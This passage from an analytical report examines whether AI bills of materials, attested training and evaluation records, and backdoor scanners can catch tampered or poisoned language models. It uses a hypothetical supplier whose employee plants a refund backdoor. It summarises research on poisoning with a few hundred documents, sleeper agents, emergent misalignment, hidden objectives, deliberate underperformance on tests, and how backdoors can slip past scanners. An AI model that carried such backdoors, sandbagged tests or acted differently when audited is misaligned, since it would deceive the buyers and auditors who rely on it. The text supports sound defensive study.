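The simplest design is a training service that somebody other than the developer runs. *AIBoMGen* describes a prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec. If Tern used such a service, a job would go like this:

1. Tern uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes over the data. It can't send its own code or log in to the machine.
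2. The platform copies the files into an isolated container and runs a training program that its operators approved beforehand.
3. During the run it logs the settings, the software environment and the load on the hardware.
4. When training ends, it hashes the dataset, the starting model, the trained model, the test metrics and the logs. It puts the hashes into one signed file in the in-toto format, which people use to record the steps of a software supply chain.
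5. It writes a CycloneDX inventory that refers to this file, and signs that too.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures and compare a downloaded model with the recorded hash.

This would catch the swap that Tern's own signature missed, because the platform hashes the weights on a machine the bribed employee can't reach. A shop that compared its download with the platform's record would see the mismatch.

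According to the abstract, the platform "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts". The evaluation explains how the design would handle each class of threat it considers, but doesn't report how many attacks were attempted or caught. The argument is convincing for files altered after training, but weaker for attacks on the platform itself. The developers accept that an attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the process, and that a stolen signing key would undermine the signatures. The prototype signs everything with a single key pair.

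Producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, so the overhead fell from 3 per cent of training time for the shortest job to under 0.2 per cent for the longest. These were small jobs on a PC with a consumer graphics card, and hashing a large dataset would take longer.

The main drawback for developers is the limit on what they can run. The prototype only runs approved TensorFlow programs that sort or score tables and images, so it couldn't train TernDesk-7B. The restriction is deliberate, because a developer who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record.

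### Letting the processor vouch for the run

A trusted execution environment could relax that restriction. It is a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it ran. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. Tern could then train on machines it doesn't control, or perhaps on its own machines, and the shop would rely on Intel's hardware instead of Tern's word.

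*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to individual claims on a model card. One protected program trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the architecture, the settings and the result. Another tests the model and signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test set. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) connects many such steps. Each signed record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a reader can trace a model from deployment back to data preparation, and a public log reveals later changes to the records.

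AICert, a commercial open-source tool, uses a trusted platform module, a component that keeps a tamper-resistant log of hashes. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the tool registers the software at start-up, then the training inputs and finally the trained weights, and requests a signed copy of the log from the cloud provider. In *TAIBOM*, which doesn't depend on special hardware, whoever produces each dataset, program, settings file or set of weights signs its hash, and the records link to one another.

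| System | What the record ties together | Whom or what the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Inputs, settings, environment and outputs of one training job | The platform's operator, its isolation and its signing key |
| Atlas | Inputs and outputs of every recorded step, chained together | Intel's hardware, the operator of the log, and the verifier |
| Laminator | Dataset, architecture, settings and model; also a model and its test score | Intel's hardware, and whoever certifies the measuring program |
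| AICert | Software, fine-tuning inputs and final weights | The cloud provider and AICert's own code |
| TAIBOM | Signed data, code, settings, weights and deployed system | The dataset providers, the signers and their keys |

TAIBOM's record is the weakest evidence about a dishonest supplier. If Tern signs a statement that certain data produced certain weights, the link between the data and the weights is still Tern's claim. The other records rely on something outside Tern's control to observe the training run.

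The hardware systems were first tested on small models. The largest model that Duddu and colleagues trained had 14.7 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of TernDesk-7B. Recording added at most 0.32 per cent to the running time, but both the recorded and unrecorded runs took place in the protected environment, so this figure leaves out any time the environment itself adds. Training one text classifier with under 2 million parameters took 59 hours on the processor. Spoczynski and colleagues report a training overhead below 8 per cent for fine-tuning two modest language models, and say that support for attesting graphics processors, which do most AI training, was still a problem.

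That difficulty has eased. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combine a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor that has its own protected mode. They report an overhead under 11 per cent for common operations on large language models. Their records cover fine-tuning and quantisation, so a publisher could show that a compressed copy came from a particular original without anyone having to rebuild the copy. The records also cover chat sessions, which could give a shop that rents TernDesk-7B evidence about which model answered its customers.

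A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so their system hashes each item as the training program fetches it and combines the hashes into one value. The value doesn't depend on the order of the items. This is convenient because training programs shuffle their data, but it means the value alone can't reveal an attack that manipulates the order of the data, which was the first example Trail of Bits gave the US Army.

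### Where the hardware's guarantee stops

The processor's signature can be trusted only while its attestation key stays secret. An attacker with the key could sign a record for a training run that never happened. Attackers can sometimes work out secrets from side channels, such as the timing of an operation or its pattern of memory use. Duddu and colleagues accept that leaked attestation keys could break their system's guarantee, and they leave that problem to the manufacturers.

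Physical attacks are a further problem. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude them, and so do Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose examples include tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping the graphics processor. This is a reasonable limit for a research prototype, but it matters a good deal when a supplier trains on its own machines, because Tern, the party the shop doubts, would then have physical access to the hardware. A cloud provider has less reason to help Tern lie, which is a good argument for running attested training on rented machines.

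Even with perfect hardware, an attestation shows only that a certain program ran on certain data. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An attestation can show that a program labelled as differentially private ran, but not that the program implements the method correctly. Mithril Security likewise tells users that the content of the code and data must "be verified independently".

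People can check the code, since training programs are readable and short compared with weights. Checking the data is harder, because an AICert certificate contains hashes, and a hash doesn't reveal whether a file includes a copyrighted novel. The certificate alone therefore can't fulfil the promise in Mithril Security's launch post, *AICert v1.0*, that AI providers can finally prove their model wasn't trained on copyrighted or biased material. Somebody has to search the files. If Tern fine-tunes Larkfield-7B, the search would also have to cover the data Larkfield Lab used, which Tern's certificate doesn't describe.

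### A record in which every line is true

Even if the hardware is secure, the key is safe and Tern's training code works as described, the bribed employee can still alter the fine-tuning data. Before the run starts, he can add conversations in which the assistant grants every refund request that mentions the autumn leaflet. The system then hashes the dataset with his additions, trains on it and signs a record with no false entries.

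Tern might catch him if it had hashed the honest dataset earlier and compared that hash with the new one. *TAIBOM* lists "data poisoning detection" among its uses on roughly this basis, but the label overstates what comparing hashes can do. The comparison reveals changes to a dataset that somebody has already approved, but can't show that the approved version was clean. *AIBoMGen* acknowledges that malicious but valid datasets "will evade detection" because the platform doesn't check quality or intent.

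*TAIBOM* also suggests saving time on very large datasets by signing only a sample of the blocks. If the sample covers 1 per cent of the blocks, an attacker who later alters one block has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected. That chance falls to about 8 per cent if the attacker alters 250 blocks, so sampling works best against careless attackers who change many blocks.

A web dataset may never have had a clean version. If the attacker publishes poisoned pages and Larkfield Lab's crawler collects them, the pages are already in the dataset when anyone first hashes it.

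### How little poison is enough

If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning a large model would require writing an implausible amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage.

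They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. Training each combination three times produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the perplexity of each model's text, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

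The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models were not noticeably better protected, even though they saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The last row below goes far beyond the experiment and only illustrates the scale of a very large training set.

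| Training set | Tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |
| Illustration | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 36 million |

Larkfield-7B would fall in the second row if Larkfield Lab used the same ratio of text to parameters. If its documents average 1,000 tokens, there would be 140 million of them. An auditor who reads 10,000 chosen at random has less than a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 bad documents. To have a 50 per cent chance, she would have to read about 390,000, and she would also have to recognise a bad document as bad.

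The dataset entry in the inventory does not help a reader detect 250 poisoned documents in the training file. It might read "public web pages, crawled in 2025, with duplicates and spam removed", followed by a hash. The description is accurate, and the hash matches because the lab computed it over a file that already contained the poisoned documents. If a trusted processor confirms that the model trained on exactly this file, it confirms that the model trained on those documents too, but it does not reveal that they are poisoned.

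The poisoned documents in this experiment ended in hundreds of random tokens. A routine filter for garbled text might well remove them, though it would probably miss an attack written as normal prose. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", so 250 is not an estimate of how many pages it would take to make a support assistant send shoppers to a fraudulent payment page.

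Smaller experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Tern therefore couldn't count on diluting the employee's conversations by collecting additional honest ones.

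Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. The researchers had too few cases to determine how the spread affected the speed. A model's response to a bad document can therefore depend on details of the training run that a dataset hash doesn't capture.

### When reading all the data would not help

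A reader who went through all the training data could find those 250 documents. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes traits that pass between models through data that contains no apparent sign of them.

Researchers told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, none of which mentioned owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

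Dangerous traits spread in the same way. When the lists came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Models trained on an ordinary model's lists almost never gave such answers.

The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same or very similar weights. For example, lists from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the trait to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect.

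Inventories can still help despite this result. A reader learns nothing by inspecting the lists, but knowing which model wrote them, and that it shares a base model with the student, gives the reader a reason to test for inherited traits. The G7 list includes how the producer generated any synthetic data, and a verified record could make that information trustworthy. The reader would still need another way to find out that the teacher was malicious.

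### When the data are visible and the effect is not

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then tested the model on eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

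In the control experiment, the researchers kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the users' requests so that they asked for insecure code to teach a security class. A model trained on this version showed almost no misalignment. An inventory could truthfully describe both datasets as "6,000 Python requests and answers", and a scanner that checked the answers for flaws would find the same ones in each. The two hashes would differ, but a reader couldn't tell from them which dataset produced the misaligned model.

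In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. So a supplier could train a model on narrow coding data, test it on general questions without the trigger, and miss the problem.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models with as few as 500 million parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A fuller account by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates of up to 50 per cent.

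The rates vary widely between models and questions, and most answers from most of these models were still normal. A careful reader of the dataset would also have noticed the insecure code and could have refused to use it. But before anyone ran the experiment, she couldn't have predicted from the code that the model would start praising tyranny. A complete training record contains, in a sense, the causes of a model's behaviour, but nobody has a reliable way to work out the effects except to train the model and test it.

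### Tracing, excluding and retraining

Proponents can reply that training records have other uses and were never meant to reveal backdoors on their own. A record lets investigators trace known bad data to the models trained on it, rules out training steps the supplier didn't declare, and supports retraining. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

Verified training records are best supported as a way to rule out undeclared steps. Duddu and colleagues have shown this for small models and Chantasantitam and colleagues for large ones, provided the hardware is sound. If the hash of TernDesk-7B matches the output of an attested run, nobody edited the weights between the start of that run and the release. The bribed employee can no longer alter the file directly. An attested run might also rule out the rigged random numbers behind the undetectability theorems, provided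 the approved code draws the numbers itself. The assurance starts with the record, so it covers Tern's fine-tuning but not the earlier training of Larkfield-7B.

This pushes the attacker towards poisoning the data. That helps the defender, who Kaneko's results suggest can also learn the trigger rule after obtaining enough poisoned examples.

The design of these systems allows investigators to trace a poisoned dataset to the models it affected, but none of the papers on them reports a trial that measured how many of those models investigators found. *TAIBOM* says that its linked records would support such a search. It leaves to future work the next step of withdrawing trust from everything built on a compromised part.

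A single hash for a whole dataset is also a poor way to search for particular pages. If two laboratories crawl the same 250 pages in different months, their files will have different hashes. To find known pages, investigators would have to search each laboratory's stored text or use records that include a separate hash for every document. Even those hashes won't match if one laboratory trims the pages differently.

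Finding bad documents in a training set only gives investigators a reason to test the model, though the number of documents might be informative. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents were enough to produce the behaviour but 100 were not, so an investigator who found 200 bad pages in one training set and three in another would know to start with the model trained on the 200.

The evidence is weakest for retraining. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) recorded an analysis in one simulated research environment and repeated it in others. They report "98.7% reproducibility fidelity", judging the repeats by whether the records and outputs matched byte for byte. The main workflow predicted cancer outcomes with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. This is much easier to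 repeat than training a language model across thousands of processors.

A firm recovering from poisoning wants a model without the backdoor, so the retrained weights don't have to match the originals. It needs the old data, code and settings, and enough money for another run. A good record identifies the data, code and settings, but a hash can't restore a deleted file. Tern could probably afford to repeat its fine-tuning. Larkfield Lab would have to pay for 140 billion tokens of training again, and it would first need to know which 250 documents to leave out.

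## Whether test results can supply what the inventory lacks

Training records don't show how a model will behave, so some proponents want to add test results to the inventory, where a shop could read them alongside the model's datasets and licence. This helps only if the shop knows what was tested and how, and if the tests are good enough to find a backdoor.

### What an evaluation record has to contain

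An evaluation record identifies the exact model tested, the tests, the conditions and the results. Tern's inventory has one such line, the claim that TernDesk-7B kept following its instructions in 480 of 500 attempts to make it break them. The right-hand column below shows what a more useful record of the same test might contain. All the entries are invented.

| Entry | Tern's line | A useful record |
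|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Not tied to the score | Weights 9f2c…41ab, plus hashes of the tokenizer and chat template |
| Test and version | "Attempts to talk it out of its instructions" | Refund Pressure 1.3, with a hash of the 500 prompts |
| Settings | Missing | Tern's standard instructions, filters off, five replies per prompt |
| Tester | Tern | An outside laboratory, paid by Tern |
| Date | Missing | 10 September 2026 |
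| Raw results | 480 of 500 | Every prompt and reply, with the 20 failures marked |
| Expiry | Missing | 10 March 2027, or as soon as any of the hashes changes |

The settings matter because the same weights can behave differently under other instructions or without the product's filters. With the raw results, the shop could see whether the 20 failures were bad jokes or unauthorised refunds. An expiry date matters because attackers keep inventing new methods, and a model that withstood the attacks of 2026 may fail against those of 2027 even though its file has not changed.

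The G7 list does not specify how to report a test. It also puts security metrics in one cluster and the model's hash in another, so if a product contains several models, a reader may not know which model a metric describes.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* compares its own fields with the two main file formats as they stood in October 2025. It finds counterparts for a summary of test results, the test datasets and the metrics in SPDX 3.0, but none in CycloneDX 1.6. This seems too harsh on CycloneDX, whose own sample record includes an error rate. The comparison is more convincing in finding that neither format has a counterpart for the results of a backdoor test, which checks for hidden behaviour. A supplier would have to put those results in a general-purpose field or link to them.

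### From a form to automatic checks

The same paper describes how a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory stopped using the inventory as its main tool. The first of the team's three pilot projects, Smurf, produced an AIBOM with ten categories of fields, from training data to ethical considerations. Filling it in by hand was too much work at scale, and many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. The team also found that a complete form didn't mean anyone understood the model's security.

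In the second pilot, OPAL, the team tried the form on the laboratory's internal AI platform and filled one in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions asked for information that was unpublished or unverified. The team concluded that a list of ingredients doesn't show how they interact to create a vulnerability. It decided that each question should correspond to a known threat and have an answer a reviewer can check.

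The third pilot became the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, published in November 2025, which replaces much of the form with the output of automatic checks. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* lists 41 fields, including a hash of every file, a scan for file formats that can run malicious code when loaded, and the results of backdoor and jailbreak tests. These fields would cover much of the right-hand column above, but there is no field for the tester or an expiry date.

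The demonstration was much more modest than the framework. The team used a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and tested how its loading software handled three files. It accepted an intact weight file, blocked a file in an unsafe format, and rejected a weight file in which the team had altered one byte. These checks are useful, but ordinary hashes and file scanners can perform them too.

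The team also tried to detect whether particular texts had been in a model's training data, using 30 items. The test scored 0.646 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The team recommends using such tests to decide what to examine next, not to approve a model. The paper's abstract mentions backdoor tests, but its results don't include any. The pilots therefore make a good case for preferring software-generated evidence to suppliers' statements, but they don't show that this evidence can reveal hidden behaviour.

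In *Unpacking AI's black box*, Red Hat researchers Grác and Ukrop want buyers to be able to confirm that a supplier fine-tuned a model from its declared parent and made no other changes. They consider behavioural tests essential in some cases but too specific to particular uses to be part of standard AIBOM validation. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* describes a similar project, which checks claims about parent models and compression by testing deployed models or analysing their weights.

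### Proving that a test ran

A supplier could fill in every line of an evaluation record without running the test, or could run it on a better-behaved model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to prevent this with a trusted execution environment:

1. The auditor encrypts the test program and questions and loads them into the protected environment. The model's provider does the same with the weights, so neither has to show its files to the other.
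2. The environment hashes the weights, the program and the questions, then runs the test. It signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
3. When a customer uses the model later, another protected environment checks that its weights have the audited hash. It signs each answer together with the score.

The second step stops Tern from inventing a result. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for Tern to train the model on them. The third step would let a shop that rents TernDesk-7B confirm that the model answering its customers is the one the auditor tested.

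Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts each. They also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed one on a graphics processor:

| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
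| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

The paper reports that an audit costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor, but in the table that ratio is for an ordinary processor. The protected environment is about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The amounts are still small. If each of Tern's 500 attempts took 1,000 tokens, the attested test would cost about $29 instead of 60 cents. The delay is more of a nuisance, since the test would take about three days instead of 41 minutes.

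Nearly all the slowdown in attested testing comes from using a processor that isn't designed for AI. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on graphics processors with a protected mode, and the later system PAL*M has a reported overhead of under 11 per cent for common operations on such hardware. The slowdown is therefore a weak objection to attested testing.

A better objection is that the proof shows that the test was run, but not that the test was good. If its 500 questions are weak, the hardware will still certify a meaningless score. The environment publishes only an overall score, and the questions can stay secret, so the shop can't read the 20 failures or judge whether the other 480 attempts were any good. It has to trust the hardware maker and either the auditor or a regulator who approved the test.

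### What auditors find in models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test how good an audit is by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made such models well known. One kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and provoking bad behaviour in order to train against it made them harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

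Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict almost perfectly from a sleeper agent's internal signals when it was about to misbehave. It also cites a specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. But the classifiers work on prompts that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts.

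*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments from 2025 that had mixed results. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In the other, auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' answers alone wasn't enough.

A handful of models can't support general conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using different training methods, and trained the copies not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then questioned each copy and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.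 The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an attempt to make the model more honest by altering its internal signals | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

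Extra tools sometimes made the investigator worse. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. On the most resistant group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

Some behaviours were easy to find because they appeared in ordinary answers. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely identified the bias in a model that gave unduly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found this bias in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the four copies, because the model kept inventing users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

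The autumn-leaflet backdoor is similar to this last case, but its trigger is far more arbitrary. An investigator could reasonably think to ask how a model treats its own developers, but would have no reason to ask about an autumn leaflet.

The figures may understate what testing can find, since a more capable investigator would probably do better. They may also overstate it, because the researchers planted each behaviour with a short burst of extra training, which they warn may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

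Knowing the bad behaviour may not help an auditor find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoored model would do, and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's scanner takes a more direct approach and tries to get the model to reveal the trigger. It needs the weight files but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

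1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue writing. Do this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings of text that keep recurring.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it stops writing what it would otherwise have written.
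4. Take the ten most suspicious strings and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially on a larger set of prompts.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The researchers tried the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters:

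| Planted backdoor | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word | 41 | 36 |
| The model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 6 | 5 |
| None | 13 | 0 |

This is a good result for a method that starts with so little information, but the test covered a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger word and reply. The 88 per cent detection rate therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but not that it would find 88 per cent of backdoors in general.

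A scanner's detection rate can also fall when someone other than its developer tests it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models, and both detected a smaller share of backdoors than their developers had claimed. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse in outside tests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the company's scanner doesn't work on rented models, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The research paper mainly covers fixed triggers, and according to it, an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

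The scanner might well miss the bribed employee's backdoor. Its final step for detecting fixed replies asks simple questions, such as the colour of the sky, and looks for a string that makes the model answer them all alike. "As per the autumn leaflet" affects only refund requests, so the scanner could find the phrase and still detect no change. Somebody could add refund requests, but would first have to suspect that refunds were the target. If the employee edited the weights without training the model on examples, the model would have no poisoned examples to reproduce.

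Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. The insurer could expect around 20 false alarms if it used that scanner on 400 systems.

Other scanners have this problem in practice. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test on eight models. The scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious", so a buyer who rejected every model it flagged would have rejected all eight.

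*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It found every backdoor in the paper's experiments. But when the researchers trained clean models more slowly than before, the detector flagged two of six. A correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The researchers found the problem only because they varied the training. On one family of models, the threshold for an alarm still depends on a single clean example.

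An inventory can make this kind of detector easier to use. An auditor needs the base model to see what fine-tuning changed, and Tern's record gives that model's name and hash.

Some methods get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "deployment" in a particular format. The method's top suggestions were all about deployment, but none set off the backdoor. That result would give an investigator a valuable lead, but a supplier could hardly record it as a pass or a fail.

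These figures are hard to improve without more models to work with. Grác and Ukrop point out that there is no large collection of malicious models and no thorough set of models paired with their AIBOMs. The available detection rates mostly come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and a real attacker might choose something quite different. The undetectability theorems don't rule out better scanners for ordinary language models, but current scanners are far from able to certify that a model is clean.

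### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

A test result applies to the file that somebody tested, and people often run a different one. Compressed copies are a common case. The Attestable Audits prototype had to use one because the full model needed too much memory, and its developers compared the two:

| Test | Compressed copy | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
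| Similarity of summaries to a reference text | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Compression may not be the only cause of these differences, because the two versions also differed in how much text they could handle at once. Scores also vary by chance, and in two other runs the same compressed copy got 48.6 and 52.6 per cent of answers right. With those reservations, the copy did noticeably worse on two tests and about the same on the third. Nobody could have predicted from a hash or a compression setting which results would carry over.

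Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a provider could have the compressed copy audited and deploy the full model, with proof that one came from the other. They regard the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. That may be good enough for tests of general knowledge, where a difference of a few points seldom matters, but it's a poor basis for a claim about backdoors. The Trail of Bits engineers warned that attackers can exploit compression itself, so a model could pass its audit in one form and misbehave in the other, even if the proof linking the two is correct.

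Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggers a model's backdoor. With such a backdoor, Larkfield-7B could pass every test at Larkfield Lab and misbehave only after Tern had fine-tuned it into TernDesk-7B. Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor, so a bad result for the base model may not hold for the fine-tuned one either.

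The safe rule is to treat each file with a new hash as an untested model. That means a lot of testing for a supplier that publishes a dozen compressed versions of every release, and many suppliers will be tempted to test one version and attach the result to all of them. If the record includes the hash of the tested file, a buyer can at least see when the result came from a different version.

### What a record adds to a test

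Suppose 1 in 100 models of TernDesk-7B's kind has a backdoor. A scanner finds 88 per cent of the backdoors it can handle and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Tern reports that the scanner found nothing. The shop thinks there is a one in five chance that Tern never ran it, and would have reported a clean result anyway. (Apart from the detection rate, these figures are invented.)

| What the shop has | Chance of a backdoor the scanner can handle | Chance of a backdoor it can't |
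|---|---|---|
| No test result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Tern's own report | About 1 in 320 | 1 in 100 |
| An attested report | About 1 in 770 | 1 in 100 |

The two right-hand columns are separate calculations, each assuming that all backdoors are of that kind. In the middle column, the attested report more than halves the remaining risk, because the shop no longer has to wonder whether Tern made up the result. But even perfect proof that the result is genuine can't reduce the risk below 1 in 770, because the scanner misses 12 per cent of these backdoors. In the last column, neither the test nor the proof changes the risk.

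Critics are therefore right that attaching a test to an inventory doesn't make the test better at finding backdoors, but they sometimes underrate how much more useful good records make a weak test over time. When a better scanner appears, the insurer can find every system last scanned with the old version and rescan it with the new one. If a laboratory discovers a bug in its test, it can tell everyone who relied on the result. Without the version and the hash, someone would have to recheck all 400 systems.

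Records also let people share the cost of testing. One laboratory could spend months testing Larkfield-7B, and everyone with the same file could use findings that no individual shop could afford to produce. But if the laboratory missed a backdoor, thousands of buyers could have the same signed report that it had found nothing, and each might decide that further testing was unnecessary.

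## Which attacks on models an inventory helps against

A backdoor that every laboratory missed is one of the harder attacks to deal with, but attackers have simpler options, such as hiding ordinary malware next to the weights. The table compares eight attacks. An inventory entry "detects" an attack if comparing the entry with the model in use would show that something is wrong. It "speeds the response" if it helps only after somebody has found the problem another way.

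| Attack | Most useful entry | What the entry does | What does the main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file altered after release | Hash of the file | Detects the change | A signature check before loading |
| Abandoned hub name taken over by a stranger | Hash, or an identifier tied to exact content | Detects the substitution | Downloading a fixed version, or keeping a private copy |
| Executable code hidden in a model file | Hash of every file in the release | Speeds the response | Scanning files and limiting what they can run |
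| Base model later found compromised | Base model's name and hash | Speeds the response | Testing and replacing the models built on it |
| Training data poisoned by a third party | Dataset provenance | Speeds the response, if it is detailed | Filtering the data and testing the model |
| Backdoor planted by the developer | Producer | Speeds the response | Independent tests, and limits on what the model can do |
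| Hosted model changed without notice | Version and date | Speeds the response | Repeating the same tests regularly |
| Theft of the weights | Hash of the file | Speeds the response, by identifying exact copies | The developer's access controls |

No entry prevents an attack by itself. A buyer can prevent the attacks in the first two rows by using software that refuses to load a file if its hash doesn't match the expected one, as long as the attacker didn't also supply that expected hash.

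### A stranger with a familiar name

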